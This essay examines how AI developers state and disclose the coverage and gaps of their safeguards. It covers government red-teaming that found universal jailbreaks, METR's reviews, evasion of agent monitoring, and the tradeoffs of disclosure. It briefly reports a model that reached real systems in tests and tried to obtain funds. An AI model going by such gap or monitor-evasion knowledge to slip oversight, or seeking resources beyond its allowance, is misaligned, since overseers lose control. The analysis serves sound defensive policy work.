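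The statement also lets reviewers distinguish a false claim from an intended gap. If a reviewer finds the classifier off on a platform where the company claimed it was on, the company has made a false statement. Without a written claim, the company could say it never meant the classifier to run there, and the reviewer couldn't check.

### What government testers received

Testing a safeguard's strength takes far more access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute. Both bodies attacked several versions of the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and testing continued afterwards. Anthropic gave them four kinds of help that ordinary customers don't get:

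- They received early versions of safeguards, so they could find faults before launch.
- They received models with no protection, full protection and levels in between. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defences. "Helpful-only" versions also let them score more precisely how harmful an answer was.
- They received documents on how the safeguards worked, which weaknesses Anthropic already knew about, and exactly which requests its rules prohibited.
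- They could see the classifiers' scores directly, which helped them refine their attacks.

The testers found a range of weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched some of them individually. In one case it restructured the safeguards, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not others of the same type.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that both companies gave the institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and that this access helped its evaluations.

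The list of prohibited requests is the closest thing here to a boundary statement. A tester who gets a detailed answer about radioactive material needs to know whether the classifier was supposed to block it. According to Anthropic, the documents helped testers concentrate on the most valuable areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". That is plausible, but Anthropic is describing its own programme. The testers also had the unprotected models and the classifier scores, so nobody can tell how much the documents alone contributed.

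Access can matter just as much for other safeguards. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic and got past the company's monitoring of AI agents with modest effort, though monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have detected this almost immediately.

### METR's review of the automated research argument

Reviewers can also ask whether a developer was right to leave something out. The most detailed public example is METR's May 2026 review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report. That section covers the risk that AI could automate research in fields where very fast progress would be dangerous. It assesses a model's capabilities rather than a safeguard, but its argument depends on scope and assumptions just as a safeguard's does.

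Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe by this route from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very low. The argument had three steps:

1. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, so the company uses it as an early proxy for research in other fields.
2. Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating AI research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to settle this, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.
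3. This is enough to consider the risk low for now.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists the non-public material behind the review. Anthropic provided an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, the survey questions, and details of how it had followed up with participants. METR also used material from its March review of a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the same model (METR, 2026), including passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

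METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the absence, after months of use, of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. If METR had only had the report's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

Many of its criticisms concern the survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 employees had chosen it, their estimates could have been anywhere from 0% to just under 50%, so the survey couldn't have established that the risk was very low.

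METR also thought the survey's wording might have nudged people towards low estimates. The introduction said Anthropic would use the answers to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up with the five people whose initial answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Based on its own randomised trials with software developers, METR also doubted that employees can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

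Two other criticisms are about scope. Anthropic did not explicitly argue that automating AI research would become dangerous before automating other fields, such as biology or cybersecurity. METR thought this was probably true but wanted evidence comparing the fields. The argument also covered only full automation. If AI ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction, progress could still speed up enormously, and the same dangers could follow.

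METR graded its agreement with five of the section's main claims. It agreed with four and was uncertain about one, the claim that the first two steps are "sufficient" to consider the risk low. METR could grade this claim about scope because Anthropic had written it down. If Anthropic had gone straight from the survey to the conclusion, a reviewer would have had to work out the missing step before questioning it.

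METR expected Anthropic to make two changes in response. The report had stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold, and Anthropic was to clarify that one participant had never directly answered the question. Anthropic was also to add the word "modest" where the report described the software improvements. METR wrote a second version of its review that dropped these two criticisms but kept both criticisms about scope.

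The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy addresses part of what METR wanted. It gives reasons for concentrating on AI research: the field probably suits AI's current strengths, is easier to assess, and could speed up every other threat. It also counts a doubling in the pace of AI progress as crossing the threshold if automation is plausibly responsible for much of it, even when people still do some of the work. It doesn't include evidence comparing AI research with other fields.

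Readers without special access can also judge exclusions, using the published text and some knowledge of recent events. In a commentary on the August risk report, thezvi calls it odd to leave cyberattacks out of the main threat models, while acknowledging the argument that they may not be catastrophic enough on their own. thezvi also objects that the misalignment section covers only intentional harm by AI systems and excludes honest mistakes, arguing that much of the damage in OpenAI's recent incidents was incidental and that some of it affected the company's training process.

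### Looking for what is not on the list

Judging whether a list is complete is the hardest of the four tasks, because the reviewer has to find what the developer has not mentioned. The Office of Rep. Casar faced this problem when it asked Anthropic to rule out further incidents. In a follow-up letter, it complained that nothing in the company's response suggested that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. It had also asked about evidence other than transcripts, but it could not check that evidence itself because the company held the records.

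A reviewer inside the company could compare the list with contracts, payments and server counts, as the company itself should. Interviews would also help, because someone who manages contractors may mention a platform that the safety team has never thought about. In its pilot review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) spoke to key employees as well as reading internal documents.

Ideally, the reviewer would search for gaps before reading the developer's list. Comparing the two lists then gives a rough estimate of how many gaps both have missed. If the developer lists *a* unprotected surfaces, the reviewer finds *b*, and *c* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

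a × b / c

Suppose the developer lists 12 surfaces, the reviewer finds 8, and 6 are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 8 / 6 = 16. Together they have found 14, so about two are probably still missing. The formula, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, assumes that the two searches are independent and that every surface is equally easy to find. A forgotten server is hard for everyone to find, so the real total would probably be higher. The estimate would be worthless if the reviewer had copied the developer's list.

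This also partly answers the worry that reviewers will test only what is listed. thezvi doubts Anthropic's eight routes to harm for a related reason: success against them is good evidence about other dangers only if the company didn't prepare specifically for them, just as an exam is a poor test of students who have seen the questions. A reviewer should therefore keep some tests secret from the developer.

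Reviewers can also write their own risk assessment instead of reviewing the developer's. METR did this in its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says it wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public evidence it could publish but had no editorial control over the public report. METR also stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers can't verify that statement, but they could hold METR responsible if it were false.

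### How much an audit can assure

A review based on a company's answers deserves less confidence than one based on inspecting the company's servers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference clear.

| Level | What the audit involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavier reliance on information from the company | The best current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
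| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough checking to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The paper doesn't discuss boundary statements, but its levels suggest how an auditor could check one. An AAL-1 audit could test a classifier on the public app. Judging whether the list of surfaces is complete seems to require at least AAL-2, since the auditor has to look beyond one product, and nobody can yet rule out that a company has deliberately hidden a surface.

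Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover a company's internal use of models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions, as well as its public products. They warn against drawing conclusions about a whole company from one component. Anthropic's contractor platforms illustrate this mistake well.

The paper also calls for every audit finding to state its assumptions and the conditions under which it is valid, and to lapse automatically when these no longer hold. A boundary statement could supply many of these conditions. For example, an auditor might find that "the classifier blocks 98% of harmful requests in the public app, in the nine languages tested". If the company then added a surface, the finding would still be true of the app, but any claim about the company's whole service would lapse until someone checked the new surface. The paper suggests continuous automated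 monitoring for changes in settings, which might have caught the flag that turned off Anthropic's classifiers long before an annual audit did.

### Matching reported flaws to a boundary

Most people who discover a flaw in an AI product are not auditors. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a 2025 proposal by 34 authors for a standard form that outsiders could use to report flaws. The form has fields for the system involved, the time, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it, which of the developer's policies it violates, and tags to help set priorities. For flaws in a model's answers, the proposal also recommends reporting how often the bad answer appears.

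The question about policies comes closest to a boundary check, but an answer can violate a policy even when no safeguard was meant to stop it. If the form also had a field for the relevant entry in the boundary statement, a developer could sort reports quickly. Here is how that might work for the invented biology classifier:

| What the researcher reports | Entry in the boundary statement | What the company learns |
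|---|---|---|
| Help with a listed pathogen, in English, in the public app | Covered | The classifier has a weakness. |
| The same help in a language outside the nine tested | Untested | It has its first evidence about that language. |
| Help with a chemical weapon | Excluded | The team behind the chemical classifier should look at it. |
| Help with a listed pathogen on a contractor platform with no classifier | None | The statement is wrong, and there may be other missing surfaces. |

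The last report is the most valuable, but a researcher might be afraid to send it, because a company's terms of service can be broad enough to deter such research. Longpre and Appel recommend that companies promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules of engagement. They also point out that many companies with reward programmes for AI flaws accept only security problems, so many safety classifier failures would have no proper reporting channel.

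The proposal includes a central body that would pass reports to everyone affected, since a flaw in one model often exists in similar models. Boundary statements from several developers would help this body decide whom to contact. For example, a developer whose classifier has never been tested in some language should probably hear about a failure in that language, even if the report concerns a competitor's model.

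### The problem of narrowed scope

Developers write their own statements of what a safeguard covers, so they can make it look better by claiming less for it. Suppose testers send a classifier 900 harmful requests in English and 100 in other languages. It blocks 891 of the English requests and 40 of the others, or 93.1% overall. If the developer then says the classifier covers only English, it can report 99%, even though the classifier hasn't changed and people who write in other languages can still get harmful answers.

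Anthropic has narrowed the scope of its safety policy more than once. In 2025 it amended the policy to exclude more insiders from its security standard. It argued that the weapons threat it was worried about required large numbers of people to have an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to provide than a theft. It added that few employees could steal the model. Because the policy states both the change and the reason for it, a critic can object that a thief might publish the weights, which would give everyone an unguarded model at once.

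In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for help with developing new biological and chemical weapons. The Next Web reports that the threshold now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August Anthropic reported that its models might significantly help relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold. thezvi considers expert substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario. thezvi also predicts that when a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, AI companies will tend to change the threshold. thezvi accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but wants a much higher bar for loosening them, especially when a company is about to break the rule.

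Narrowing would be less attractive if a company kept testing against the same set of requests after changing the scope and published both the old and new figures. In the language example, readers would then see 93.1% next to 99%. The company could also give a reason for each change to the statement. Auditors could choose their own measures, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, so that a company couldn't improve its results by changing what is measured.

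A company can still make a narrow claim. But a narrow claim, unlike a vague one, leaves a visible gap that the company has to fill with another safeguard or defend as acceptable.

### Who decides on access

Developers also decide which outside reviewers can test a model before release. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic did not let the AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Only selected US organisations could use the model, but that restriction does not by itself explain the decision, because it also applied to the previous version, Mythos 5, which the institute was able to test. The institute could test Mythos 5.1 later, but that would be too late to influence the safeguards before launch.

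Access can come with conditions on what a reviewer may publish. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review of the automated research section, but it didn't, and it made no redactions. It allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, could make access less dependent on the company's goodwill. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) reports that OpenAI supports a bipartisan US House proposal to require them at frontier developers. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed giving such teams access similar to an employee's. They would be much better able than a visiting reviewer to notice an unlisted surface. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told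 Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour on their own. Among other things, she wants companies to be required to fix the deficiencies testers find.

The third premise is therefore true, but for most tasks only if reviewers have access. An informed reader can question an exclusion using only a public list. Reviewers usually need the developer's cooperation, or a law that compels it, to confirm where a safeguard runs, test it thoroughly or look for surfaces missing from the list.

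### When Anthropic must allow an external review

Anthropic's policy requires external review of a risk report in two situations. In the first, the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that an outsider couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions from what remains. The company's leaders and its oversight bodies decide whether a report meets this description, and a finding by any one of them is enough.

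In the second situation, the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review, a power it gained in April 2026. It can ask for a review of the whole report or only some sections, and the result can be public or private.

Under the first rule, a vague report on a very capable model could avoid compulsory review more easily than a detailed one with some passages removed. Redacting a list of surfaces without classifiers could help trigger a review, but if Anthropic never writes the list, there is nothing to redact.

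The rules for the review itself are stronger. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve them. They receive the report within a week after the board and the Trust do, with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must address whether the report has enough information to assess the risks, which would be a natural place to object if it doesn't list a safeguard's gaps. They can publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

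No compulsory review was publicly known by mid-August 2026. METR's review of the February report was voluntary because Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 was well below the threshold. After the August report disclosed the contractor platforms, The Next Web and thezvi both noted that the Trust could have requested a review but had not.

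## The risks of disclosing gaps and ways to limit them

The fourth premise is that developers can disclose their gaps in a way that does more good than harm. Outside reviewers can promise confidentiality, but anyone can read a public list of gaps, including people who want to get around the safeguards. Competitors, lawyers and journalists will read it too.

### Showing attackers where to go

The most serious risk is that attackers will use a published list of gaps to find unprotected routes. Suppose Anthropic had announced in December 2025 that its biology classifiers were off on its contractor platforms. An attacker would have learned which jobs to apply for, and according to The Next Web, Anthropic now thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors at that time, for instance as a red-teamer.

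Experts in computer security often reply that there is "no security through obscurity". The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Soldiers have the opposite slogan, "loose lips sink ships". The legal scholar Peter Swire tried to work out when each side is right. In a post to Full Disclosure, a security mailing list, he said he was studying how far Kerckhoffs's assumption generalises.

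Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises his answer, which depends on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. This table gives his names for the four combinations, with invented examples about AI safeguards.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: "Our biology classifier ignores questions about hacking." | Open source: "We have not tested the classifier in Swahili." |
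| Helps attackers a lot | Military: "The classifier is off at these 12 laboratories", followed by their names | Information sharing: "This setting, in software that several developers use, turns off both blocking and logging." |

The second statement reveals little, because anyone can try a request in Swahili in a minute. It might also lead researchers who speak the language to offer to run a proper test. Publishing the laboratories' names would give a thief 12 targets, and the public could do little to protect them. Other developers need to know about the faulty setting, but they should hear about it privately first.

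Kerckhoffs's principle also suggests testing whether a gap would still be safe if attackers knew about it. If the 12 laboratories guard their passwords well, an attacker who learns of their exemption still can't use it. If the company's staff would be alarmed to see the exemption in print, they are relying on secrecy. They should then write "secrecy" in the boundary statement row that names the safeguard relied on instead, so that a reviewer can question it.

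### How much secrecy is worth

Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) explains that Swire's model includes a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attack. Secrecy works best against a first attack and much less well when attackers can easily try again and again, as they can with firewalls and mass-market software. *Security by Obscurity*, a response from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, says secrecy makes more sense when probing is "impossible, expensive, or pointless".

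Keeping a gap in an AI safeguard secret may delay attackers by only a few hours or by many months. Suppose a classifier on a public app fails in one language out of 200. An attacker can try all 200 in an afternoon, so withholding the language gains the company a few hours. Now suppose a company hires people through 40 vendors, and the classifier is off for one vendor's staff. An attacker who has to get hired to find out, and who can manage one job a month, will need about 20 months on average. Publishing the vendor's name would cut that to one month.

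Keeping a gap secret does not protect against people who already have access. Any contractor on Anthropic's platforms could have discovered the gap by asking one dangerous question. A public announcement would have increased the danger mainly by attracting new people to those platforms.

Monitoring is a special case because secrecy about it can help the defender a great deal. The attacker may be an AI agent, and a public list of unmonitored internal tools could end up in the next model's training data. Anthropic's filters have already failed to keep some unwanted transcripts out of its training data. Reviewers and security staff need the list, but the company should keep it out of public documents and files that its agents can open.

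### Whether the gap can be fixed

Publishing a software flaw often improves security because a fix is usually easy to write and spreads quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn AI researchers not to assume the same of their own field. They give the example of criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which nobody can patch. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research with potential for misuse will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

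That argument is about research that attackers can use against society. A gap in a developer's own service is often closer to a bug in a website, which the owner can fix in one place for everyone. For example, if a classifier is off on a platform the developer runs, its engineers can switch it on.

Gaps in a model's safeguards are harder to fix once its weights are openly released. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a researcher who showed in 2003 how to make a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, building by building. The developer of a downloadable model has a worse problem, because it can't replace the copies people already have.

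Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that a publication helps attackers of middling ability, in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", because the most capable would have discovered the information anyway and the least capable can't use it. An intelligence service probably learns nothing new from a statement that the company's weight protections can't stop a state. But naming a website where anyone can use the model without a classifier would be very useful to an amateur who would never have found it alone.

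Whether to disclose a particular gap depends mainly on whether attackers would find it anyway, whether and how fast the company can fix it, and how severe the harm could be. Suppose an unannounced gap leads to 0.01 serious misuses a month, and a fully described one leads to 0.05.

| What the company does | Months until repair | Misuses a month | Expected misuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells nobody, and puts off the repair | 11 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
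| Publishes everything, and repairs the gap quickly under pressure | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Publishes everything, but the repair is difficult | 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Tells a regulator, and publishes after the repair | 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Full publication is better than silence if it speeds up the repair enough, and otherwise makes things worse. Telling a regulator first gives the best result here, but only because the regulator gets the company to act within two months. If the regulator did nothing, the outcome would be the one in the first row. Severity multiplies every figure in the last column, so a mistake about timing does far more harm for biological weapons than for spam.

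Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers deciding whether to publish a result ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". They reject some researchers' argument that withholding a result is pointless because somebody else will soon publish it. If every developer published its safeguard gaps at the same level of detail, attackers could compare the lists and choose the developer with the easiest gap. This is a good reason for all developers to leave names and locations out of their lists.

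### Two tests of timing

Two events from late 2026 show what can happen while a known problem is still open.

On 21 October, PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, received emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported them after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web. Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's December postmortem. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation.

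The PHP flaws were in code that other people had installed, so each site needed the update. A developer with a gap on its own platform doesn't have to wait for thousands of other people to act. The PHP flaws are more like gaps in a safeguard that other organisations run, such as OpenAI's classifier for images of child sexual abuse.

Any developer could have a similar leak. A company that keeps a gap confidential while repairing it should decide in advance how it would shut the platform down if the gap leaked, much as the BBC limited access to its site. Early evidence about the damage from a leak is mildly encouraging, but it covers only five days and can't separate the effect of the precautions from luck.

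The second event concerns weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI had found and reported to the US government. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research, but the companies did not announce a pause in their statement.

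Replacing a widely used cipher can take years, so this case is most like a safeguard gap that nobody can close soon. The companies told the public that the findings exist but kept the details to a small group. It is uncertain how long this will work. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who favours careful disclosure, argued in December that no one can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

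The case for telling outsiders about a weakness is stronger in cryptography in one respect. Weak ciphers protect other people's systems, and the owners of those systems can't replace a cipher they don't know is weak. When a company's own classifier isn't working, the company already employs the people who have to fix it.

### Competitors and courts

A detailed account of a safeguard could help a competitor copy it. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises a later paper in which Swire treats this risk separately from security. Secrecy can help a company compete even when it does not make anyone safer.

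Most statements about gaps reveal little of commercial value. For example, a rival can't learn how to build a classifier from reading that a company has turned its own off on internal tools. The exceptions are gaps that reveal how the safeguard works, such as a type of text it can't read. A rival could also use the list to look for the same gaps in its own products, which would benefit the public.

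Legal risk is harder to dismiss. If a company has written that its classifier is off on some platform, and someone uses that platform to cause harm, the victims' lawyers can prove the company knew about the gap. Politicians can also use admissions. After Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had reached real systems during tests, the Office of Rep. Casar publicly demanded more information within two weeks. Its follow-up letter lists questions the office considers only partly answered, including how a model tried to obtain funds and how close it came to succeeding.

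Staying silent about gaps may not protect a company for long. In American lawsuits, each side can usually demand relevant internal documents from the other, and a jury may think worse of a hidden list of gaps than of a published one. A company that cares only about lawsuits might therefore be safest not looking for gaps at all. Lawmakers could weaken this bad incentive by preventing plaintiffs from using a boundary statement as the only proof of negligence. That protection should end if the company misses its own deadline for fixing a gap.

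### When silent rivals look safer

Suppose one company has six gaps in its safeguards and publishes five, while another has ten and publishes none. A customer who compares the two companies' documents will probably choose the second company.

Anthropic's August 2026 report had some of this effect. The Next Web put the contractor chats in its headline, and it could not have run a similar headline about a rival that had disclosed nothing. The blogger thezvi thought the failures Anthropic disclosed made OpenAI's look less extraordinary. But expert readers may reward candour even when the press coverage is bad. Thezvi also came away with a slightly better opinion of Anthropic, having expected mistakes at least as bad and not expected the company to reveal them all.

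Few companies seem to find the reward large enough. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with companies and researchers, assessed progress between 2025 and 2026 on reporting incidents and disclosing policy violations. It rated progress as moderate among leading developers and limited among everyone else.

A law requiring every large developer to disclose gaps would remove most of the disadvantage of disclosing them first. Until then, buyers and graders can help by treating a safety case or system card that doesn't list gaps as incomplete.

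### Lists that bury or reassure

A long list of gaps can hide the most important ones. If a system card lists 60 exclusions in alphabetical order, few readers will reach "Weights, theft by states" near the end. A company could even use such a list to hide a serious gap deliberately while still claiming to have disclosed everything.

The company can first list the gaps that no other safeguard covers, then those that depend on a single safeguard. The invented company would use the first page to describe theft of its weights by states and the escape of AI agents from test environments. It can mention in an appendix that its biology classifier ignores chemical weapons, since another classifier handles them.

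A long list of gaps can also reassure people falsely, because it looks as if the company has checked everything. To limit this risk, the company can explain how it searched and report how many gaps came to light in the past year, separating those its routine checks found from those others reported. If outsiders found most of them, readers should expect the list to be missing more.

### Redaction in practice

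Developers have sometimes published one version of a document and shown reviewers another. Anthropic's policy lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as reasons for removing text from a public risk report, and does not rule out others. The company promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly, though it warns that many justifications will be "very high-level". State laws on withholding impose a similar duty to explain.

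A reader can therefore see that something is missing without learning what it is, as with the redacted appendix in Anthropic's February 2026 report.

Anthropic has changed how it words the commercial reason for redactions. In its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic (2025) removed commercially sensitive text only where no "commensurate public benefit" justified revealing it, and it used nearly the same test in its early 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. The policy's clause on intellectual property has no such test, although the company says it will aim to minimise redactions and asks outside reviewers to judge the balance.

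METR tried out that reviewing role on the pilot report. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), staff compared the full and public versions and considered four questions:

- What kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- Do its stated reasons hold up?
- Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's?
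- Does any missing passage bear on the reviewer's disagreements with the report?

The redactions were fairly small and concerned how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ between generations, and how its internal research was going. METR found them justified on balance and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, so readers could trust that the rest was intact.

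METR did ask for one change. Anthropic had removed its evidence that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and that Opus 4.1 was not dramatically more capable than Opus 4. METR's conclusions depended on this evidence, so it thought readers needed a summary. The final version states that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in computing power behind Opus 4 and some details of how Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 differ, but it omits the estimate.

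*Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this kind of arrangement a great way to publish risk reports without leaking sensitive information. It worked well for that report, but none of the subjects METR listed was a place where a safeguard was switched off, so the pilot doesn't show how Anthropic would handle a list of such places.

Anthropic removed one incident completely from the August 2026 report. Claude Mythos 5 reviewed the draft and considered the incident among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models are aligned. According to The Next Web, the model argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic wrote that, with more time, two of the model's three criticisms would have been worth addressing in more detail, but the criticism of the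 redaction was not one of those two.

An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic was right to withhold the details, which might really be dangerous. thezvi's overall verdict on the report depends partly on the assumption that the withheld material is no worse than the rest. Anthropic could have helped by stating in one sentence the type of incident, the safeguard involved and whether the problem still exists. If even that was too risky, it could have asked an outside reviewer to judge the redaction.

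The other large developers' practices are less well documented. The best evidence comes from METR's assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Each company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing text highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgement it acknowledges was subjective. This rule is weaker than Anthropic's promise to disclose every redaction. Companies could also leave the project without anyone announcing it.

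METR avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies, and sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither well supported nor important to the assessment. It says it made such choices partly because it needs good working relationships. Leaving companies unnamed keeps one that discloses its gaps from looking worse than one that doesn't, but a customer who reads that "one developer" has an unmonitored system can't tell whether that developer is their supplier.

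### One gap described three ways

The invented company from earlier sections had 12 million requests in November that it could not match to any known surface. Suppose its engineers trace them to a platform where 3,000 freelancers rate translations. The freelancers work for one of the company's 40 vendors and can type anything to the model. A setting meant for internal tests has kept the biology classifier off on the platform since August. Fixing this safely will take until 24 December.

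On 15 December the company publishes this notice:

> Our biology classifier has been off since August on one platform where outside workers give us feedback. The model's own refusals still apply, and we have limited the platform to an older, less capable model. We expect to switch the classifier on by 24 December. For public safety, we have left out the vendor's name and the cause. We will publish the cause after the repair.

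It also prepares two fuller versions.

| Version | What it adds to the public notice | What its readers can do |
|---|---|---|
| For vetted reviewers and regulators | The vendor, the number of freelancers, the models they could use, the monthly traffic, and the results so far of a search for misuse | Log in before and after the repair to test the classifier, question the search, or press the company to close the platform sooner |
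| Internal | The name of the setting, the servers and accounts affected, and the suspicious transcripts | Repair the setting, look for it on other servers, and investigate particular accounts |

Ordinary readers can use the public notice too. A customer learns that the gap is on a feedback platform, not in the app. Staff at another developer can check their own feedback platforms right away. A journalist can ask on 25 December whether the company met its deadline.

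An attacker who reads the notice learns that a job with the right vendor would give access to a model without a classifier. But there are 40 vendors, and the repair is nine days away. Even a lucky applicant would probably start work too late, and would find only the older model. If the repair were a year away, the same notice would be much more dangerous, and the company would have to describe the platform only as "one non-public platform" or close it.

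Regulators' copies can leak, so they should not include the name of the setting or any harmful answers. A reviewer doesn't need either to check that the classifier is on. The internal version is the most dangerous of the three, and only the people doing the repair and investigation need all of it.

After repairing the gap, the company can publish the cause, the dates, how many people had access and what the search found. Attackers gain little from learning about a closed gap, while other developers can check their own systems for a similar setting. Anthropic followed roughly this order with its contractor platforms, describing the gap only after closing it.

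The company should set a deadline for this final notice, perhaps 30 days after the repair, and a date by which it will tell the public more if the repair is repeatedly delayed. According to a commentary published by CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, secrecy gives some protection because it makes an attacker work harder, but it becomes a problem when the owners of a system try to suppress a known flaw indefinitely.

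### Gaps that stay open

A company can't set a date for fixing some gaps. It may never be able to stop a determined state from stealing its weights, and it may always exempt some laboratories from its classifier. It can still disclose these gaps by category, as Anthropic did when it wrote that a very capable state might well obtain its model's biological abilities. Such states could presumably have worked this out without Anthropic's statement.

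The fourth premise therefore holds for most gaps, provided that "disclosing" a gap can mean telling different readers different amounts. It would be false if disclosing meant that every developer had to publish full details immediately. It is also doubtful for a gap that an amateur could use but not find, that could lead to mass deaths, and that the company can't close, because even a vague public notice of it might do more harm than good. Such a gap is a more serious problem than the question of what to publish, and the company should tell a regulator about it before selling the model.
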